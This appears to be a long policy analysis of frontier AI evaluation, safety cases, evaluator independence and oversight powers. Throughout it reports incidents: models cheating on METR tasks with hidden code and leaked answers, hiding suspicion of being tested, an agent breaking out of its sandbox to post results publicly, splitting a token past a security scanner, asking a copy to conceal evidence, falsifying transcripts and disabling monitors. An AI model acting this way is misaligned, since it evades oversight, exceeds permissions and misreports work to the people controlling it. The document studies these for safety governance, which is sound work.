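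An OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, has written of AI models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. For now, when a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, evaluators can analyse those samples separately. Developers might be tempted to train the suspicion away, which could produce a model that no longer suspects anything or one that still does but has stopped writing it down. A model that hides its suspicion in this way would be worse than the original.

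### Scores that are too low or too high

Capability tests can also understate what a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out its full ability. In tests of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. It also found that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the software around it condensed its earlier work, which kept the important parts available.

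Good elicitation takes time, and evaluators often have little. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, so it narrowed its assessment. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, at least twenty are often necessary. An accurate result from those four days could still be weak evidence of what a patient group of experts could get from the model in three months.

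Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes cheat. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. When METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

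METR usually counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours but removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

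It is hard to say which scoring rule is right. The 11.3-hour figure could be too low, because a model that cheats at a task may also be able to do it honestly, but the 270-hour figure counts work the model never did. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. That was a sensible judgement about an ordinary successor to earlier models, but the trend would be a poor guide to the abilities of a model that departed from it.

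The same problem had already affected GPT-5.4, though less severely. Its time horizon was first estimated at roughly 13 hours, but people who reviewed the records found that some of the successes were cheating and cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

### Whether AI helps a novice in the laboratory

A test score also does not directly measure the harm that a safety assessment is about. A model may answer virology questions better than most experts, yet give little help to someone with no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help novices, in the largest trial of its kind.

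The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

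Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. Across the tasks, people with AI tended to get through more of the steps even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

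The main result supports only limited conclusions. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants did that the trial couldn't reliably detect even a fairly large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. The participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

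The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 would not let large numbers of beginners do this work unaided. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. A new trial would take months to plan, run and analyse, and developers would probably have released better models by then.

### What tests can prove

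Testing is still useful, because one convincing success can prove that a model is dangerous. Even a success needs checking, as METR's experience with cheating shows, but this is much easier than confirming that a model lacks an ability.

Tests can also give a developer enough reason to hold back a product, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model exceeded its scope and was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. OpenAI could decide that this happened too often without knowing exactly how often it would happen in real use.

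Mallen also draws a reassuring conclusion. He told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current models game their tasks, they aren't doing so for any long-term goal. Researchers can study why models misbehave without a million clean trials, by varying the situation and reading the models' reasoning, though the conclusion holds only for the models they studied.

### Evidence from training and internal use

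Evaluators can also look beyond tests. For example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

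The experiment involved only four teams and one planted fault, so it can't show how often such audits would succeed. The teams also knew that they were looking for something, and the training data contained strong clues to what it was, which nobody would have planted if the model had acquired a bad aim by accident. Still, the experiment supports the idea that auditors who can see how a developer trained a model may find problems that they would miss by questioning the model.

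Internal use adds evidence about how a model behaves on real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed in a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff had told the model to post its results in a public programming contest only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and used it to submit the results there. On another task, it split a password-like token into two pieces to get it past a security scanner.

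OpenAI paused the model, built new tests from these incidents and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI itself judged everything they missed to be minor. The replays were an imperfect test, because a model doesn't always try the same thing again.

This is a reasonable way to learn about failures that a company can survive. But the company learns only after something has gone wrong, and it can't always undo the result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Its spread did no harm, but the spread of a leaked model or a biological design could.

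GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing things, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious faults. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR added that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

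A falling number of incidents is therefore ambiguous, and METR writes that evaluators can't resolve the ambiguity with traditional tests before release. They would have to examine how the developer trained the model. If training had rewarded the model for hiding its intentions, a clean record would be much weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI has disclosed that automated graders could read its recent models' reasoning during some of their training, which may teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. An outsider who tested only the finished model could hardly have discovered that the graders had this access.

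### Moving the burden of proof

If nobody can prove a model safe or dangerous, the decision to go ahead depends on who has the burden of proof. Usually, a developer releases a model unless tests reveal a serious problem. A safety case reverses this by requiring the developer to argue for the model's safety before going ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have used such arguments in the past. Each safety case covers only a stated use, so an argument that a model is safe as a chatbot wouldn't justify giving it access to a company's servers.

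METR's three numbers show how much the burden of proof can matter. Under a hypothetical rule against releasing any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could be released if a regulator had to prove that it was over the limit, because the standard method gives 11.3 hours. It could not be released if the developer had to prove that it was under the limit, because another way of scoring the same attempts gives more than 270 hours.

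Apollo's work inside OpenAI shows what part of a safety case might look like. According to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

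The four claims depend on each other. A record of no attempts during internal use is weak evidence unless monitors would have noticed an attempt, and a clean test result is more convincing if nothing in training rewarded deception. No single claim would be enough, but together they could support a conclusion that testing alone could not.

OpenAI published broader guidelines at the end of September 2026, on the day it was reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or the day after. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alignment, containment and monitoring as their three pillars. Developers would measure how often models recognise tests and stop if the figure passed a set threshold. They would keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and a monitor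 would automatically pause a training run when it detected serious misbehaviour. Senior leaders would have to approve the run after hearing the arguments against it, and the documents would have to describe the remaining risks.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines also did not cover internal or public use of the finished models. By 18 November the company had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

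A burden of proof normally needs a judge to decide whether it has been met. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve a training run. They may be demanding, but they all work for the company that wants to train the model. The board's safety committee oversees safety decisions, and outside evaluators can examine parts of the argument, but neither the guidelines nor the later document gives an outsider the final decision.

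Safety cases have failed in industries with much more experience of writing them. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. AI developers could easily make the same mistake with a model that resembles its predecessors.

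Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks OpenAI's list would be a large improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that it relies on listing risks, since a list contains only what somebody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. This would make incidents easier to count, because blocked attempts are more common than disasters.

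### Whether any safety case could succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject any safety case for superhuman AI, however carefully written. Developers can test a model only while they can still correct it or switch it off, but its safety depends on how it would behave once they no longer could. In their view, no test can reproduce that situation, because a capable model would detect the difference. Engineers usually learn about such surprises from accidents. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with early aircraft, which became safe over decades of crashes and new rules. The column sees little prospect of certifying any AI model as safe, and adds that anyone who accepts the fear of losing control must also accept that AI would be the first technology people cannot safely learn about by trial and error.

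Amodei takes the opposite view in his second essay on pacing the frontier. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation will be enough for much more powerful ones.

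Both sides can accept all the evidence from today's models and still disagree about whether its lessons will apply to stronger ones. The studies of evaluation awareness give the pessimists some support, since models seem to get better at recognising tests with training. But the auditing experiment also gives the optimists some support, because researchers found a hidden aim without having to trust the model's behaviour. If such methods kept working as models improved, a developer could eventually make a convincing case for a model's safety; otherwise, the alternative would be a treaty to halt development.

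OpenAI's leaders have since moved partly towards the pessimists. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, now argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want every developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed capability limit. At the first limit, the developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor what its models were doing.

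Such a rule needs a measure of capability that everyone accepts. OpenAI favours perplexity combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its models' scores to encourage a common standard, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

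## Whether evaluators who depend on a developer can report freely

An outside evaluator could verify OpenAI's perplexity scores if the company let it run the calculation on the internal code. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator to publish a disappointing result even though OpenAI decides whether to invite it back. Other industries have had this problem for much longer, and some of the best evidence on it comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

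### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the factory's pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

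*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks also earned more.

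Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The reforms made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest auditors. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

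The trial can't show which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depended on each other. If a plant still chose its auditor, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with re-checks.

This is strong evidence that the same auditor will report differently when the client can't reward a favourable result. It is less clear how much of the remedy would work for AI. A pollution auditor compares a pollution reading with a legal limit, and a second team can take the reading again ten days later. There is no such simple check for whether a model is inclined to deceive its developer. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest audits, because Gujarat's regulator could shut them down.

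The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest at Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. When one of Andersen's own experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen's worldwide reputation gave the firm a reason to be careful, but the partners who dealt with Enron had a large client to keep. Congress later restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

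### Evaluators who take no fee

METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it does accept free use of their models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they refused payment from OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack but accepted free API credits.

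METR can afford to do this because it has donors. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donations can also create a conflict of interest, though a weaker one, because some of the wealthiest people who care about AI safety own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, have pledged to give away most of their wealth. An evaluator that came to rely on such gifts would have some interest in Anthropic's share price, even if the company never paid it.

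Commercial evaluators have more direct ties to developers. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consultancy Accenture, which has a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt its models. Both ties resemble the extra business that Andersen had with Enron, though neither shows that an evaluator would hide anything.

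Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs access. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without involving the companies, because the models' weights are public, but it can't study OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal systems without an invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

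The Hugging Face report is unusually frank about this pressure. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stand by their conclusions, and the published findings were serious, including that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. Readers therefore have good reason to trust the facts in the report, but perhaps less reason to judge from its tone how worried the investigators were.

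METR has also published criticism without losing access. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, and in October the company gave METR much deeper access. This is encouraging, but METR is the best-known evaluator, and Anthropic would have attracted a lot of attention by dropping it. A small firm hoping for its first contract would have less protection. The public also can't tell how many findings evaluators have softened or left out.

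### What each contract allows

In September, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors a few days later. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of 5 October. Anthropic's position appeared to soften within days. It told Reuters that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

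The table compares the resulting terms, drawing on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* for Anthropic and on Wijk and colleagues, Mowshowitz and Transluce for OpenAI.

| | Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Anthropic, tiers 2 and 3 (METR is in tier 3) | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
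| Who pays | Not specified | METR takes no fee | No fee; OpenAI gave API credits | Not specified | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who approves the evaluators | Anthropic chooses the organisation | Anthropic chooses the organisation | OpenAI invited the team | OpenAI chose the organisation | OpenAI approves each person |
| What the developer may redact | Anything, since it must approve publication | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
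| Whether the evaluator may disclose redactions | Not specified | Yes, and may dispute them publicly | Yes, in a summary statement and agreed wording | May explain how they affect its conclusions | May say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Remarks by employees | Not specified | Staff may talk freely to METR; rules on publication not specified | Not specified | Need OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof | Not specified |
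| Findings on unreleased models | Not specified | Not specified | Published, with redactions | Not specified | May not publish |

Anthropic's higher tiers offer the best terms for an evaluator with bad news. The company can remove only certain kinds of information, and the evaluator can tell readers that it disagrees. OpenAI's right to redact non-public information could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, so what the evaluator can publish depends largely on OpenAI's restraint. OpenAI showed some restraint in August, when it let investigators publish 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning quoted in their private report. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

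Apollo's rule on employees' remarks could cause more trouble. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds a log that proves it or if OpenAI formally attests to it. Otherwise, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit because engineers can be wrong and a published rumour could be unfair to the company. But an employee's testimony is most useful when there is no log, and in that case OpenAI decides whether the public hears it.

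Transluce can't publish anything about OpenAI's internal-only models, although access to such models is one of the main reasons to work inside a developer. It will send its complete findings to the OpenAI board's safety committee. If Transluce found a serious fault in an internal model, the committee would know about it, but the public might not.

A notice that the developer has redacted something warns readers that evidence is missing, but they still can't judge that evidence for themselves. Evaluators can sometimes help. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report and publicly discussed the redactions, so at least one outsider had compared the two versions.

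### Why developers want limits

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. An evaluator who has spent months with a developer's training methods will still know them after moving to a competitor. The developer might suffer a large loss and never be able to prove how it happened.

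Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March, and that attackers later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a non-profit that holds the secrets of several developers will probably attract more determined attackers.

The hardest cases involve information, such as a model's architecture, that is both valuable to competitors and important for safety. A blanket right to publish would be unreasonable here, but a developer could let evaluators publish their conclusions and show the evidence to a second outsider bound by the same duty of secrecy.

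Developers have less justification for requiring their approval of a whole report before it is published. Anthropic says it reserves this right with new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides establish a working relationship. A right to correct mistakes and remove specific secrets would address most of the risk. Approval also lets a company delay a report or block one it simply dislikes.

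### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The three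 researchers also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account in its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a significant breach of trust that the researchers' open letter didn't mention. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It declined to give details because it normally keeps employment matters private. It promised to keep working with outside assessors, and announced its four pilots the following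 month.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But it is asking the public to trust an investigation it ran itself. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while OpenAI's staff made no comment. He expects people to speak less freely whichever account is true.

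He is probably right. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, and the safest course is to tell evaluators very little. Clear written rules would help. The list of staff whom Apollo may talk to has drawbacks, but anyone on it can at least show that the company approved the conversation.

### Legal protection for people who speak up

California's SB 53, like the Illinois law, bars retaliation against employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger to officials or to certain people within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

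Neither law covers reports to an outside evaluator, so a researcher who took a concern to METR would have to rely on another law or the company's permission. They also don't protect the evaluator's own staff, who aren't the developer's employees. By contrast, the EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors as well as employees.

Company policies fill only some of the gaps. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a row over non-disclosure agreements that appeared to make staff ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that the policy lacks detail on specific protections and sends complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Most of OpenAI's staff can be dismissed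 at any time and may lose lucrative future payouts. Few would want to rely on the chance of winning a lawsuit years later.

### Possible remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for evaluators to agree on the terms they will accept. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can see where those conditions fell short of the standard. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have also signed a letter in which evaluators ask for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

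A shared minimum standard for contracts would cost very little, but it depends on evaluators all refusing contracts that fall below it. If METR alone refused one, a developer could hire a less demanding firm and still announce that it had an outside evaluator. An evaluator that refused would also lose whatever it might have learned. Transluce accepted terms that stop it from publishing on internal models, but its six weeks inside OpenAI may still be more useful than refusing on principle. The standard would have more force if investors, insurers or governments disregarded assessments that didn't meet it.

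Pooled funding would copy one part of the Gujarat trial. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay evaluators. Developers could easily afford the levy, since even several audits at a few million dollars each would cost far less than training one frontier model. Choosing who runs the fund would be harder, because developers would want seats on its board. They might also withhold money after a bad report unless a law required them to pay. Pooled funding would mainly help commercial evaluators, because METR already works without fees and depends on developers for access instead.

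Having a third party assign evaluators deals with access more directly. A developer that couldn't choose its evaluator would have less power to reward a lenient one, especially if it also had to give every assigned evaluator the same access. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms for a fairly routine job, whereas only a few organisations can study a frontier model's training. Random assignment might send a biosecurity group to examine a system for monitoring agents. An independent body could instead offer a short list of qualified evaluators and let the developer reject one for a stated conflict of interest or security risk.

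Developers would probably resist. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate".

Re-checks would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, but they may be worth the effort because evaluators who knew that someone might repeat their work would have a good reason not to soften their results. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests or read the same set of transcripts. OpenAI's four evaluators are mostly working on different questions, so they can do little to check each other's results. Adding a second team would require more staff, computing power and access to secrets, which developers would dislike.

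Developers and critics both worry about evaluators who leave to work for a developer. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who joins its rival may take secrets along. A cooling-off period, which makes people wait before moving between evaluators and developers, reduces both risks, but evaluation organizations would find it harder to recruit if the job delayed a better-paid career. Private contracts may not be enough to impose this wait, because California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from taking a new job. The state could write a waiting period into law, but it dropped a twelve-month one from its bill on AI auditors.

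Reuters also reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would divide a very small workforce. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can notice when one company's monitoring misses something that the other's would catch. If the rule applied only to individuals, METR could keep separate teams and share general lessons between them, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to stop working with one of the two companies.

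## Who can stop a model after a bad finding

An evaluator who is free to report a bad finding still needs somebody to act on it. Suppose a developer argues in its risk report that its internal agents are safe partly because a monitor blocks dangerous actions. On her 20th day at the company, an outside evaluator discovers that the agents can switch the monitor off. The developer hasn't released the model, but its staff use it every day to write code and run experiments.

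In early October 2026, OpenAI itself reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an outsider had found the problem, what happened next would have depended on her contract and on where OpenAI did business.

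### Day 20 at Anthropic and OpenAI

If the evaluator worked for METR at Anthropic, she could tell the company's risk assessment staff, and managers could restrict the agents the same day. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, so METR could publish them after Anthropic made its narrow redactions. METR would probably withhold the details until Anthropic fixed the monitor, because publishing how to switch it off could help a later model do so.

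METR couldn't order Anthropic to stop using the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the company's policy as giving the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust vetoes over big advances in capability. But a broken monitor on a model that staff already use isn't an advance, so the vetoes might never apply. The trust may also request an outside review of a risk report, though thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August edition.

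OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a clearer escalation process. Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee would have no release to halt in this case, but it could presumably make OpenAI repair the monitor or take the agents off sensitive work. The published terms don't say how quickly anyone must respond.

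Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public wouldn't learn of a bad finding about one from it. OpenAI's earlier contracts were similar. Excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the output of unreleased models as confidential and require evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything, but they permit disclosures that a law or court order requires. A legislature could therefore oblige evaluators to report serious findings to officials without anyone renegotiating such a contract. California, Illinois and the EU have so far put the duty to report on developers instead.

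### Day 20 under the law

The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall on day 23 in Illinois and day 35 in California. Neither deadline would apply if the evaluator had told an agent to disable the monitor and it succeeded, because that would be a test, and both states exclude deception that a test was designed to provoke. If she instead found in old records that an agent had disabled the monitor unprompted during real work, the developer might have to report it, provided the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

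Otherwise, officials might learn of the problem from the developer's next regular summary of internal risks, or from an employee. The developer may have trusted the monitor when it published its risk report, but claiming good faith would be harder if it repeated the report's argument on day 21. The state could seek a fine for a misleading statement. Neither state's AI law lets an official order the developer to stop using the model.

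According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the framework Anthropic wrote for regulators contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the company could use an unmonitored agent internally without breaking any promise a state can enforce.

The European Commission can tell a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but this doesn't help much with a model that was never on the market. The Commission would have a stronger position if the developer also sold a model in Europe that relied on the same monitor, though somebody would first have to tell the Commission about the fault.

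The table lists the steps in the case from discovery to repair. "No one" means that nobody outside the developer's management has a clear power or duty at that step.

| Step | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | California and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the board | No one has a published duty | Transluce may approach the safety committee, which receives its full findings | No one | No one |
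| Telling a government | No one | No one | The developer, by day 23 or day 35, if the discovery counts as a critical safety incident | Probably no one while use is internal |
| Telling the public | METR, after narrow redactions | No one while the model is internal-only | No one now; from 2028, Illinois developers must publish a redacted yearly audit | No one |
| Halting internal use | No one | Unclear; the committee can require safeguards | No one, unless the Attorney General sues and a court agrees | Probably no one |
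| Halting a later release | No one | The safety committee | No one, unless a court agrees | The Commission, for the European market |
| Checking the repair | METR, while Anthropic lets it stay | Transluce, until about day 42, if OpenAI grants the access | From 2028, an Illinois auditor at the next yearly audit | The Commission, once the model is on the market |

Everyone who could act within hours works for the developer. That may be enough when they want to fix the problem, as they probably would in most cases. It may not be enough if the developer thinks the evaluator is exaggerating, or would lose weeks of research by taking the agents offline. Charnock and colleagues propose requiring the developer to publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then to report its progress. Outsiders could then at least see when it missed its own deadlines.

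The public might have to wait even to learn of the finding. METR and Redwood published the results of their summer pilot at OpenAI about ten weeks after finishing it. If this finding took as long to publish, the public would learn about the monitor around day 90.

### What outside findings have changed

Outsiders have persuaded developers to change tests, reports and safeguards. In one well-documented case in 2025, OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Outside assessors reviewed the method over several weeks, and their recommendations changed the final training process. OpenAI publicly recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is a reasonable way to overrule an evaluator, since readers can judge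 the reasons.

METR's reviews have affected Anthropic's arguments more than its conclusions. In May, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the section on automated research if it had relied only on the evidence there. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported that conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It also expected changes to the public version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, of which it had reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. In October, METR questioned the method of the August report's section on misalignment but, as thezvi summarises it, affirmed that the risk was low.

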